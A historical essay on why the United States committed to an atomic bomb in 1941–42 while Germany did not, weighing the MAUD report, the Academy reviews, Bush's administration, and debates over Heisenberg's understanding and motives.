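In mid-July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft of the MAUD report. In August, Lyman Briggs still had British papers on uranium locked in his safe. By early December Bush's deputy had announced an "all out" effort to build a bomb. The rival explanations predict different turning points. If officials were waiting for a credible estimate, policy should have changed soon after the draft arrived. If Briggs was the obstacle, it should have changed when someone bypassed him. If access to the president mattered most, it should have changed after Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October. If American entry into the war was decisive, little should have happened before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

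### Two reviews of the wrong problem

Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron and director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, expected the United States to enter the war and thought the government was moving too slowly on uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *Program Review*, he met Bush in New York, and Bush concluded that he was mostly right. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, and the appointment quickly brought money for plutonium work at Berkeley and for a mass spectrograph (an instrument that sorts isotopes by mass) at Minnesota.

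Bush also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the whole programme. It is unclear whose idea this was. Smyth credits Briggs, who wanted an impartial opinion. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, writes that Bush decided in April that he must either push uranium work ahead or suspend it until the war ended. Both accounts could be true, but if Goldberg is right, Bush was still prepared to suspend the work.

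The review committee, under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, reported to the National Academy of Sciences on 17 May that uranium might have three military uses. Aircraft could scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. Reactors could drive submarines and other ships, about three years after the first chain reaction. Bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945".

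The committee described a chain reaction entirely in terms of slow neutrons. It thought a bomb would need concentrated uranium-235, or some other element that split when it captured a slow neutron, but it gave no figure for the critical mass. Without one, it had no reason to hurry isotope separation. It wanted that work to continue, but without the "urgent emphasis" it recommended for natural uranium. Most of the report was about which moderator to use. According to Goldberg, the committee recommended a budget of $350,000 for six months.

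Lawrence approved this report, so his complaint that spring was more about the pace of the work than its direction. The committee had also learned from the British, though mostly about reactors. It cited Hans Halban's heavy-water experiments, asked for him to be flown over, and noted that some British experts expected military applications sooner than it did.

Bush wanted to know whether uranium would be useful in a war that might be close, and the committee had not told him. He added two engineers to the committee and asked again. Compton was in South America, so William Coolidge submitted the second report, on 11 July. According to Atomic Archive, the group endorsed the first report and supported further work for scientific reasons, but could promise no immediate applications. A week later Bush's research committee, the NDRC, approved a further $267,000 for uranium research, based on the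 May report and a presentation by Briggs. The money was for a programme aimed mainly at a reactor.

### The draft and the safe

Several days after the second report, according to *Turning the Corner*, the NDRC's London office forwarded the draft MAUD report to Bush and Conant. Unlike either American review, the draft gave a critical mass for fast neutrons, a bomb design, a proposed plant and an estimated date for the first bomb. It arrived at a good time, because on 28 June Roosevelt had put Bush in charge of a new and stronger organisation, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Conant took over the NDRC, which now sat under OSRD.

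Mark Oliphant came to the United States in August, puzzled that the Americans had not responded to the British reports. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) quotes his recollection that Briggs, "this inarticulate and unimpressive man", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. The museum dates the MAUD report to March 1941, four months too early, which makes Briggs's silence look longer than it was. Smyth writes that George Thomson did not transmit the official version to Conant until 3 October, so Oliphant probably found a draft or earlier papers in the safe. Roff (2019), in *Making the Jitterbug Work*, adds that the British had also sent the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Washington, where it did not circulate among American physicists either.

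Briggs had kept the British work from the people best able to judge it. But by the time Oliphant complained about the safe, Bush and Conant, who had the power to change the programme, had been able to read the British case for about a month. This considerably weakens the usual charge against Briggs.

*The indiscretion of Mark Oliphant* recounts that Oliphant travelled to Berkeley to see Lawrence instead of going home. His instructions allowed him to share information freely with Americans who were already in on the secret, but he discussed the MAUD report in front of Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist who had not been let in on it. Conant wrote to Bush, "Oliphant's behaviour does not help the cause of secrecy!" Roff credits Oliphant with having "jump-started" the American commitment. When he returned to Britain, however, he was criticised for talking so frankly, and he resigned from the MAUD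 technical committee.

In September, Lawrence, Compton and Conant met in Chicago. In the reply reported by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant told the other two that he had urged Bush to keep uranium "in wraps" until the war ended, but that they were now showing him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon". He said that if anyone was going to build one, the United States had to be first, and that this would take an all-out effort.

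This was an odd thing for Conant to say if the draft had already convinced him in July. He may have wanted to test how serious the two physicists were, or his words may have been embellished in the retelling. The simplest explanation is that the British figures had impressed but not quite persuaded him, and he wanted American physicists he trusted to vouch for them. If so, Oliphant's visit mattered because it turned Lawrence into an advocate for the bomb.

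### What Roosevelt authorised on 9 October

Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace six days after the official MAUD report reached Conant, without waiting for another American review. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he summarised the British findings, discussed what a bomb would cost and how long it would take, and stressed that all of this was uncertain.

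Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but not beyond research and development. Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and at what price, and could discuss construction needs with the Army. He would have to come back for permission to start production. Roosevelt said he could find the money and asked Bush to draft a letter for approaching the British government "at the top". Smyth adds that they agreed on a new organisation, a special source of funds and a full exchange of information with Britain.

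They also agreed to confine policy to six people: Roosevelt, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Smyth calls them the Top Policy Group. The group included neither Briggs nor any working nuclear physicist.

### The third report

Bush had meanwhile gone back to the Academy. This time he asked Compton's committee, enlarged again with chemists and a chemical engineer, to study only the bomb, including its critical mass and destructive effect. The study was partly a check on the British results.

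The committee's report of 6 November differed sharply from its report in May. It told the National Academy of Sciences that quickly bringing together enough uranium-235 would produce a bomb of "superlatively destructive power", and that this was as certain as any untested prediction could be. The members had also analysed how quickly the pieces must come together, since a stray neutron could start a weak reaction too early.

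The committee's estimate of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms because the same measurements could be interpreted in two ways. Physicists had observed a little fission in natural uranium at moderate neutron energies. If all of it came from the rare uranium-235, that isotope's fission cross section was about 3 barns, and a bomb inside a reflector needed only a few kilograms. If much of it came from uranium-238, the cross section of uranium-235 might be as low as 0.5 barns, and a bomb would need 720 kilograms as a bare sphere or 90 inside a good reflector. The members thought the higher cross section more likely. The modern value lies between the two.

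They were more pessimistic than the British about almost everything else. They expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, compared with the MAUD Committee's estimate of $20 million, and other work to add about $30 million. They also expected significant numbers of bombs within three or four years "if all possible effort is spent". This was a good forecast, as the United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later.

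They underestimated the bomb's destructive effect. They calculated that each kilogram of uranium would release the energy of about 300 tons of TNT, but put the destructive effect at only 30 tons because they thought such a fast explosion would waste most of its energy as heat. They had heard that G. I. Taylor had reached a different conclusion in England, but had not seen his calculation. The Hiroshima bomb's explosive effect was about 195 tons per kilogram.

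They supposed that it would take 500,000 tons of TNT bombs, or 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235, to devastate Germany's military and industrial targets. They did not yet picture one bomb ending a war. At the MAUD Committee's planned rate of a kilogram a day, even one ton of uranium-235 would take about two and a half years to produce.

The American and British reports were only partly independent. Smyth calls them independent evaluations because the Academy's committee did not receive the British review, but its members knew roughly what answer the British had reached. Lawrence had talked to Oliphant. Compton's appendix on the bomb's efficiency compares his own result with a secret British manuscript by a physicist named Pryce, and the remark about Taylor shows that other British conclusions had arrived second-hand. Although the cross-section argument looks like the committee's own work, its agreement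 with the MAUD Committee was therefore weaker confirmation than two independent studies would have given.

### When research became commitment

Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November and began reorganising the uranium programme at once. He moved it from the NDRC to a section of the OSRD known as S-1, with an engineering board alongside. On 6 December Conant told the section that there would be an all-out effort. Nobody had formally consulted its members, though Smyth, one of them, had no doubt that most of them strongly approved.

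Roosevelt returned the Academy's report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that "you had best keep this in your own safe". Reed dates the president's approval to late November, but according to the Department of Energy, that is when Bush sent the report, and the written reply took another seven and a half weeks. Bush did not wait for the reply, since Roosevelt's instructions of 9 October already covered everything he did that winter.

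| Date | Who approved | What they approved | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt | Faster research and a study of costs, but no production | No sum fixed |
| 16 December 1941 | Top Policy Group | Physics, engineering plans and pilot plants | $4–5 million |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt | Plans for full-scale plants, with the Army building them | About $500 million if all five methods went ahead (Conant's estimate in May) |
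| 17 September 1942 | Stimson | General Groves to run the Army's work | Top priority for materials and labour |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt | Separation plants and plutonium production | $400 million |

Funding grew in the winter. On 18 December the S-1 section gave Lawrence $400,000 for electromagnetic separation, more than the NDRC had approved for all its uranium projects by November. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942), of 9 March, lists contracts worth about $2.6 million in total. Bush told the president that the bomb now looked more powerful and more certain than in October, and would need less material. He expected to be able to choose the best methods and start production plants by the summer, and thought the War Department should then take over. Two days later, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, Roosevelt (1942) replied that time was "very much of the essence" and agreed to the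 transfer, provided the Army could keep the secret.

By May 1942, Conant thought five methods were about equally likely to succeed: three for separating uranium-235 and two for making plutonium. He did not want to drop any of them, in case it turned out to be the fastest. He was still asking whether the bomb would be decisive or merely supplementary. If it was decisive, there was almost no limit to what the country should spend, but Smyth writes that nobody knew how effective it would be.

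The plan that Roosevelt initialled on 17 June was the first to go past the limit he had set in October. The next day the Army ordered Colonel James Marshall to form a new engineering district for the work, which became the Manhattan District in August. Bush, Conant and General Wilhelm Styer, the Army's observer, still warned that the programme would interfere with other war work and advised starting with the parts that would interfere least. Progress over the summer was slow, so Bush asked for a more aggressive officer. Groves got the job in September, with a priority above munitions and landing craft. By Goldberg's account, Groves had committed more than half a billion dollars by the end of the year.

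Historians choose different dates partly because they are dating different events. Smyth puts the main decision in late 1941, when Bush concluded that a bomb was likely enough to be ready for the present war to justify an all-out effort. Wellerstein argues in *The Manhattan Project* that the S-1 work was not yet a weapons programme, because its purpose was to show that the processes worked, and he dates the real change to late 1942. He also thinks officials had a motive to blur the distinction between research and a weapons programme, since fear of the Nazis justified the early research more easily than the later stages. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), dated 15 December, is part of the late 1942 change.

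If commitment requires both resolve and resources, 17 June 1942 is probably the best single date for it. Bush did not have the president's permission to build production plants until then, and the main disputes afterwards were over method, priority and who should be in charge. But the choice that most needs explaining came earlier, between May and October 1941, when the government's main question changed from whether uranium would make a reactor to what a bomb would cost.

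### The British estimate

The two Academy reports are the best evidence that the British estimate caused this change. In May, Compton's committee offered no critical mass for a bomb and ranked separation second. The MAUD draft then arrived, and in November the committee calculated a critical mass and wanted a development engineer in charge of separation. The White House meeting also supports this explanation, since Bush had only the British figures to present and Roosevelt approved the search for a bomb without waiting for an American check on them.

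Fear of Germany cannot explain the difference, because it was there before the change and no new information had strengthened it. In May the committee had already warned against letting an enemy harness fission first, yet it still recommended mainly reactor experiments. The following March, Bush wrote that the country might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out.

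Smyth's account poses the main difficulty for the case that the British estimate moved Washington. He writes that Compton and Lawrence asked for the third review because of new measurements of uranium-235's fission cross section and growing confidence in isotope separation. Both could have come from American laboratories without any British report, although James Chadwick had asked American physicists for measurements of this kind that spring. Roff also reports Oliphant's complaint that Fermi had discussed fast-neutron bombs in detail at an open scientific meeting, so the physics was clearly available in the United States. A paper from before mid-July in which Bush, Conant or Compton's committee planned for a fast-neutron bomb would seriously weaken the case for the British estimate. The May report is the obvious place to look for such a plan, but it doesn't contain one.

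The delay after July is a smaller problem. Bush took about twelve weeks after receiving the draft to bring the matter to the president. Goldberg's claim that he let it rest for several months seems overstated, because Bush and Conant strengthened the Uranium Committee that summer, bringing in Fermi to lead the theoretical work, and Wallace received a briefing on uranium in July, according to the Department of Energy.

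### Bush's use of the reviews

Goldberg explains the decision without relying on the MAUD report. In his account, Bush twice asked the Academy a broad question and got unhelpful answers, then narrowed it to whether engineers could make a fission bomb. When the committee said yes, Bush used its report "as a warrant" to reorganise the programme.

The order of events supports this up to a point. On 9 October Bush and Roosevelt agreed that uranium work needed a different organisation. Four weeks later the Academy's committee suggested in its third report that "a reorganization of the entire uranium program may be called for", and Bush then carried one out. He had chosen the committee's question, asked for more engineers on it, and controlled what reached the president. The report probably did not change his mind about very much.

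The signs that Bush had decided he wanted a bomb all come after the British draft. By Goldberg's own account, he had been considering suspending the programme in April. In May he received a unanimous recommendation for a stronger effort, along with a warning about enemy nations. He could have used these to justify expansion, but he asked for a second opinion on the engineering instead. His skill as an administrator therefore explains how he got the programme through more than why he wanted it. A memorandum from that spring in which he argued for a bomb would be evidence that he had wanted one earlier.

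In its third report, the committee told Bush that the plant would cost several times the British estimate, that the bomb would take longer than the British expected, and that each kilogram would do much less damage. Bush passed this on to Roosevelt, and Smyth notes that he pointed out how much more conservative the report was than the British one.

Bush's organisation probably mattered most for speed. In the autumn of 1941 he could see the president, create an engineering board and award contracts without asking Congress. If the same British draft had reached Washington in the summer of 1940, it would have gone to an agency a few weeks old whose head was not sure that uranium would lead to anything.

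### Plutonium and Pearl Harbor

A third possibility is that the United States would have built the bomb anyway, because it had its own route to one and was about to enter the war. The best documentary evidence for this view is the May report by Compton's committee. The committee wrote that a reactor might produce element 94 (plutonium) in abundance, and that bombs might then follow within twelve months of the first chain reaction, plus some years of development because the material was hazardous. It expected a chain reaction within about eighteen months. Fermi's reactor in Chicago started up after eighteen and a half months, though with far more support than the committee had requested. During the summer of 1941, Lawrence's laboratory confirmed that plutonium splits and releases neutrons.

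Even this route was partly British. In December 1940, nine days after Bretscher and Feather wrote their report on element 94 in Cambridge, John Cockcroft wrote to the British liaison officer in Washington suggesting that plutonium was worth investigating, and the officer passed the letter to Lawrence. Plutonium had little visible part in the decision itself. The main text of the November report covers only uranium-235, and Smyth writes that in December Compton got permission to explore plutonium "as an afterthought". He also warns that officials often left plutonium out of the written record for secrecy, so its absence from the papers is weaker evidence than it would normally be.

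The dates weaken the argument that Pearl Harbor moved Washington to act. Roosevelt authorised the faster programme two months before the attack, and Conant announced the all-out effort the day before it. Entry into the war still helps to explain why money and urgency grew so quickly in 1942, and without it a cautious president might have taken longer to approve the June plan.

Conant had wanted to shelve uranium in favour of weapons that would work soon. In December 1941 Bush could answer with British and American estimates that a bomb was likely to be ready for use in the war. If he had had only the May report, Pearl Harbor would have strengthened Conant's case for waiting.

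## Whether Germany decided against a bomb or never understood the choice

On 5 December 1941, the day before Conant announced an all-out effort in Washington, the German Army Ordnance Office called in the directors of its uranium institutes and asked when the new weapons would be ready. Walker (2005) writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* that the army had never asked for a timetable before. By then Germany had run an organised programme for more than two years. Within about three months the army was giving up the programme, and no later authority ordered a bomb.

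Mark Walker, the historian who has worked longest on the subject, thinks officials knew roughly what uranium could do and sensibly judged that it could not affect the war. Popp and colleagues think nobody gave officials a proper basis for a decision. Some other writers credit Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, with holding the work back, while others blame him for getting the physics wrong.

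### From two letters to a reactor theory

The programme grew out of letters that Georg Joos and Paul Harteck sent to the education ministry and the army in April 1939. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports Harteck's later explanation that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". Abraham Esau, who oversaw physics at the Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body, held a meeting on 24 April and began collecting uranium. In June the Army Ordnance Office set up its own section under Kurt Diebner. Ten days before the war it took over the whole subject, drafted the Göttingen physicists at the core of Esau's group into military service and took their equipment.

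In September 1939 the army asked Heisenberg to work out how to use fission energy. His report of that December, with a second part in February 1940, became the basis of all later German work. He concluded that natural uranium could run a reactor with heavy water or very pure carbon, and that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz found that only two of the report's 41 pages dealt with explosives.

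Heisenberg wanted pure uranium-235 because he thought even a little uranium-238 would capture the neutrons at its resonance, a narrow band of energies at which it absorbs them strongly. Popp and de Klerk object that this band lies far below the energy of the neutrons in a bomb, so he had reached the right conclusion by reasoning about a reactor. Meyer and Schwarz cite the same sentence of Heisenberg's as proof that he understood the difference between a reactor and a bomb. It does show that he knew what material a bomb needed, but Popp and de Klerk have the better case about the neutrons, which would have to lose nearly all their energy to reach the resonance.

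### Heavy water or graphite

The army chose heavy water as its moderator, and accounts differ on why. Heisenberg told Ermenc, in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, that Walther Bothe had measured the neutron absorption of graphite wrongly, perhaps because he forgot the nitrogen in the air between the blocks, and that nobody checked his result. Popp and colleagues cite a recent study which found that Bothe had measured correctly, but that German graphite was less pure than American graphite.

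According to Walker, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle did check Bothe's result, and told the army that Bothe had not allowed enough for impurities. Officials accepted that very pure graphite would probably work, but thought purifying it would cost too much. Walker's account is the most convincing about the officials because it comes from the army's own report of February 1942. If it is right, they would have learned little from Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon beyond what they already suspected, and American secrecy on this point probably did less damage to the German project than admirers of that secrecy believe.

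Popp and colleagues say the army made its choice in May 1940, based on Bothe's measurement. This is hard to reconcile with the usual date for his result, January 1941.

Heavy water looked cheap because Germany had just occupied Norway, where Norsk Hydro produced it. Heisenberg estimated that a reactor would need about five tonnes. Norsk Hydro at first made 10 kilograms a month, so five tonnes would have taken some forty years. Harteck's improvements eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month, but even at that rate it would have taken more than two years to make enough for one experimental reactor.

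### Element 94

In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, reported that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could be used as an explosive. Walker thinks he meant element 94, plutonium. Popp and colleagues think he meant element 93, which decays within days, and that he learned of his mistake from an American paper.

By the summer of 1941 at the latest he had applied for a patent that named element 94. He proposed bringing together enough of it, "for example in a bomb", that most of the neutrons would cause further fissions instead of escaping. This comes close to defining critical mass, but it gives no figure. He also discussed practical uses with Diebner, and his notes put a heat engine and an explosive ahead of rocket propulsion. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the army's group, outlined a reactor for producing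 plutonium.

The army did nothing with these ideas. Before anyone had a reactor, only a cyclotron could make enough plutonium to study, and Germany had none suitable. Bothe was building one without army support. The Germans had captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris, but Popp and colleagues write that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and that the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept the uranium group away from the Paris one. Popp and colleagues call the army's neglect of cyclotrons an unresolved riddle. The neglect at least shows that the Ordnance Office had heard about a plutonium bomb but did not want one enough to pay for the first instrument needed to develop it.

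### The winter review

By December 1941 the German advance in Russia had stalled. Popp and de Klerk write that the Ordnance Office now had to concentrate on projects that would give results within about nine months. This was much stricter than requiring a bomb before the war ended. The uranium project would have failed to meet the nine-month limit even if everyone had agreed that a bomb was three years away.

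Heisenberg had just described the state of the work in a paper dated 27 November, without mentioning explosives. He wrote that a reactor needed 5 to 10 tonnes of heavy water and as much uranium metal, and that the experiment could follow about two months after the metal arrived.

In February 1942 Diebner and his colleagues summed up the project in a 144-page report. They named uranium-235 and element 94 as explosives and thought that a bomb would need "presumably about 10–100 kg". Once the first reactor worked, they wanted to develop it into a practical machine, find military uses such as powering submarines, and produce an explosive. The army concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to the Reich Research Council.

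On 26 February the Council held lectures for senior officials. Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, compared neutrons to a population in which fission was marriage and capture was death. In natural uranium, deaths outnumber births and the population dies out. In pure uranium-235, it grows enormously in a very short time, which makes the isotope an explosive "of unimaginable force". He added that the isotope was very hard to obtain.

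The physicists had a personal interest in impressing this audience. The army had just called up Harteck and Weizsäcker, and their colleagues had to use connections to get them back. According to the publisher's summary of Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the physicists had begun to "sell" their research to keep their exemptions from the front. The lecture is therefore good evidence of what Heisenberg knew, but poor evidence of how near he thought a bomb was.

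### The meeting with Speer

On 4 June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and several military commanders met the physicists. A model reactor in Leipzig, containing 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium, had recently given out more neutrons than its source supplied. Heisenberg told the meeting that a working reactor might "one day" lead to explosives a million times more powerful than existing ones. He warned that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and that if the war lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

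The forecasts that historians quote from this meeting come from later accounts. According to GHDI's *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, the physicists told Speer that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Heisenberg remembered saying about five years. GHDI adds that the authorities then dropped the project, but this is true only of a bomb, since Speer went on to support reactor research generously. Heisenberg agreed with Ermenc that the physicists had requested a sum so small that officials found it ridiculous.

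The table compares what German officials learned about a bomb with what the MAUD Committee had told British ministers.

| Source | Explosive | Amount for a bomb | Cost and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Uranium-235 | 11 kg | £5 million for the plant; end of 1943 |
| Heisenberg's report, December 1939 | Almost pure uranium-235 | No figure | None |
| Army report, February 1942 | Uranium-235 or element 94 | 10–100 kg | Too early to assess |
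| Heisenberg's lecture, 26 February 1942 | Uranium-235 or element 94 | No figure | None |
| Heisenberg's talk, 4 June 1942 | Explosives made by way of a reactor | The size of a pineapple, by later recollection | "One day"; three to five years, by later accounts |

### What the disagreement is about

Walker argues that the physicists were neither resisters nor incompetent. In his view, they did good work that looks modest only in comparison with the Manhattan Project, and the officials who declined to expand it acted reasonably. He leaves open whether the physicists "tried" to build a bomb, because that depends on whether trying means an industrial effort or doing what they could with the resources they had.

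Popp and colleagues agree that the state was right not to build a bomb, but they dispute that the physicists worked as hard as they could. In their view, nobody started a bomb project that could have failed. No German produced an account, as Frisch and Peierls had, of how a bomb would work and what it would do. Without one, no responsible official could have committed large resources to a bomb.

The scale of the work supports them. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people across 22 institutes in 12 cities, and put the total cost at about 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, slightly less than the estimate for Japan. But Walker's explanation also predicts a small project, at least after 1941. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among several causes of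 the German failure. The more precise question is whether the one figure that officials received was based on any real understanding.

### The figure of 10 to 100 kilograms

The army report's estimate was good. Its range includes the modern value for the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235, 46 kilograms. The American range of November 1941 was wider, at 2 to 100 kilograms. A German officer who read the report in February 1942 knew about as much about the size of a bomb as Roosevelt did.

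Compton's committee had set out its calculations, however, while nobody has found the German one. Walker is sure that someone did the German calculation at least once. Meyer and Schwarz agree with him that Heisenberg must have been responsible for the figure, and note that it had to cover both uranium-235 and plutonium, since Germany had no sample of either.

Popp and colleagues point out that the report praises the new explosives in its introduction and conclusion. The technical chapters in between, which draw on 140 secret papers, discuss the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones. They leave out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works.

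This is strong evidence that nobody in the project had done any research on a bomb, but weaker evidence that they did not understand one. In his lecture that same month, Heisenberg listed as known that neutrons of all energies split uranium-235, and he described an explosion in the pure isotope with no moderator. The historian David Cassidy, who wrote the introduction to the English translation, judges the lecture's bomb physics accurate in all essentials as far as it goes. The lecture did not include a critical mass or a calculation of how much uranium would split before the bomb blew apart.

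According to postwar recollections, Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked on 4 June how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and Heisenberg answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. One physicist remembered a football instead. A solid uranium ball the size of a football would weigh about 100 kilograms, and one the size of a pineapple somewhat less, so both versions fit the army's range. However, what became widely known after Hiroshima may have influenced these recollections.

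### Whether Heisenberg misunderstood the critical mass

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg would have built a bomb if he could, but that he believed throughout the war that one needed tons of uranium-235. Rose traced the mistake to Heisenberg's 1939 report. In Rose's reading, the report defined critical mass by comparing the neutrons that escape the uranium with those that fission produces inside it.

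Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread the formula. Heisenberg imagined a neutron source inside a uranium sphere of radius $R$, and compared the number of neutrons that escape each second, $n'$, with the number the source emits, $n$. In terms of the critical radius $R_c$, his result was

$$\frac{n'}{n} = \frac{1}{\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{R}{R_c}\right)}$$

A sphere at half the critical radius sends out 1.4 neutrons for each one from the source. At nine-tenths of the critical radius it sends out more than six, and the number grows without limit as the radius approaches the critical value. This is a correct understanding of criticality, similar to the one the Paris group used to judge its copper spheres. Rose's argument from the 1939 report therefore fails, although Heisenberg could have understood criticality without ever calculating the critical radius for pure uranium-235.

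The better evidence for Rose comes from the secret recordings at Farm Hall. On the evening of 6 August, after the first news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that "one needed 50 kilograms". Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself.

Later that night he explained the bomb to Hahn. He started from the 80 doublings that an explosion takes and a distance of about 6 centimetres between collisions. A particle that takes 80 steps of that length in random directions typically ends up at a distance of

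$$R = 6\ \text{cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54\ \text{cm}$$

from where it began. Heisenberg took this as the radius of the bomb and said it would weigh about a ton. (It would weigh about 13.) The reasoning is wrong because the sphere does not have to contain all 80 steps, since many neutrons can escape without stopping the reaction. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper theory and a radius of 6.2 centimetres. That is about 19 kilograms of uranium, some 660 times less than the first answer.

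Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg knew the right order of magnitude all along. They suggest that he used the crude model to simplify things for Hahn, a chemist, and that he may have inflated his first figure because he suspected microphones and wanted to keep German knowledge as a bargaining chip. This is hard to believe, because he had laughed at the idea of microphones a month earlier, as they admit, and he could have simplified the explanation without giving an answer that the day's news had just disproved.

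Heisenberg more likely once had a figure of tens of kilograms but had never worked through the theory behind it, or not carefully enough to remember it. This explains Hahn's question, the blunder and the quick recovery. It also fits Popp and colleagues' view that the physicists could have produced a theory of the bomb at any time and did not. Rose is right that Heisenberg was confused on 6 August, but he cleared up the confusion with eight days of work, and he could have found that much time during the war.

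### Whether he held back on purpose

The journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg killed the project. His best evidence is a message that Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist at Princeton, passed on to Lyman Briggs in April 1941 from a physicist newly arrived from Berlin. The newcomer reported that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible because he feared what success would bring, but that he had to obey orders, so the Americans should hurry. The message predates the project's failure, so it cannot have been written to excuse it. But it reached Briggs at third hand, and Walker finds no sign in the project's extensive records that Heisenberg ever delayed anything.

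Walker finds a change in how Heisenberg talked about nuclear explosives. He promoted them in February 1942, mentioned them cautiously in June, and left them out of a lecture in May 1943. Walker reads this as growing ambivalence, but Heisenberg could equally have been cautious because he did not want Speer to order something he could not deliver.

Heisenberg more or less confirmed the second motive to Ermenc in 1967. He said the physicists had deliberately asked for little money because they feared an order to build bombs. He added that he did not want to idealise this, since "we did this also for our personal safety". He thought the physicists might have suffered if thousands of people had worked on a bomb and produced nothing. This admission makes his account more believable, but he gave the account 25 years later, when restraint had become the most flattering explanation. *Bomb Apologetics*,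 a 1995 article in Physics Today, places the start of that self-serving story at Farm Hall, just after the news of Hiroshima. The Farm Hall recordings are therefore much better evidence of what the physicists knew than of their motives.

In the 1990s Weizsäcker gave a less flattering account of himself. He said he had hoped that the authorities, even Hitler, would have to listen to him because he was one of the few men who knew how to make a bomb, and that he had been crazy to think so. His patent application fits this account much better than it fits a plan to keep the bomb from Hitler.

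In 2023 Popp and de Klerk proposed a broader version, in which the physicists and even the Ordnance Office avoided success to keep politicians from becoming interested in a bomb. They pointed out that the teams were tiny and that nobody demanded more money. But the physicists kept trying to get a reactor going until the last weeks of the war, and they came close in their final experiment. Popp and de Klerk, writing with Reed in 2026, said only that we will never know why nobody took up the physics of the bomb, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

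Walker's 2005 argument that Heisenberg had not done his utmost also has a weak point. It relies partly on a comparison with Diebner, whose group was said to have tested a crude nuclear device near the end of the war. That claim comes from the historian Rainer Karlsch, and Popp and colleagues dismiss such a device as physically impossible.

### Whether Germany could have built one

Popp and colleagues tested the officials' judgement by applying American costs and timings to German resources. They used the V-2 rocket programme, which cost 2 billion marks, for comparison and took its roughly 60,000 forced labourers as an upper limit for a bomb project's workforce.

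They rule out a uranium bomb. Harteck had spent until 1941 on thermal diffusion, the method Frisch and Peierls had hoped would work, and found that it did not work with uranium hexafluoride. The centrifuges he tried next never got past experiments. Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion. They call this three times the cost of the V-2, but at the exchange rate they quote it is one and a half times. Electricity was probably not the main obstacle, since Oak Ridge's peak consumption would have been about 3% of German output. A more serious problem was that an enormous plant would have been within reach of Allied bombers. Germany also had no counterpart to the American work on gaseous diffusion.

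A plutonium bomb was just conceivable for Germany. The American reactors and separation plants at Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2 programme. A reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would have produced the 6 kilograms needed for one bomb in 80 days. But the first American heavy-water reactor used 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, producing 6 kilograms would take more than seventy years. Heisenberg's last experiment, in 1945, had 1.4 tonnes of heavy water and did not sustain a chain reaction.

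Germany would also have needed remote-controlled chemical processing to extract the plutonium, probably in underground caverns, and a way to detonate it. The army's experience with shaped explosive charges might have helped with detonation. Popp and colleagues allow four years for all this, from the summer of 1940 to the Allied landings in June 1944, and assume no serious delays. The Allies took more than five years from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test.

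This analysis can show which decisions mattered, but not what anyone in Berlin was thinking. If work had to start by mid-1940, the review of December 1941 came about eighteen months too late to change the outcome. Walker explains that review well, and his account fits what Leeb, the general in charge of the Ordnance Office, wrote after the war, that his office had not expected a bomb in time. Popp and colleagues explain the more important period before the review, when nobody had asked about a bomb or volunteered an answer.

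Even so, a German version of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum might not have achieved much in the summer of 1940. France had just surrendered and the war looked nearly won. Frisch and Peierls could tell the British government that only a bomb of its own would protect Britain from a German one, but few people in Berlin would have thought Germany needed protecting.

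## How much time the American delay cost

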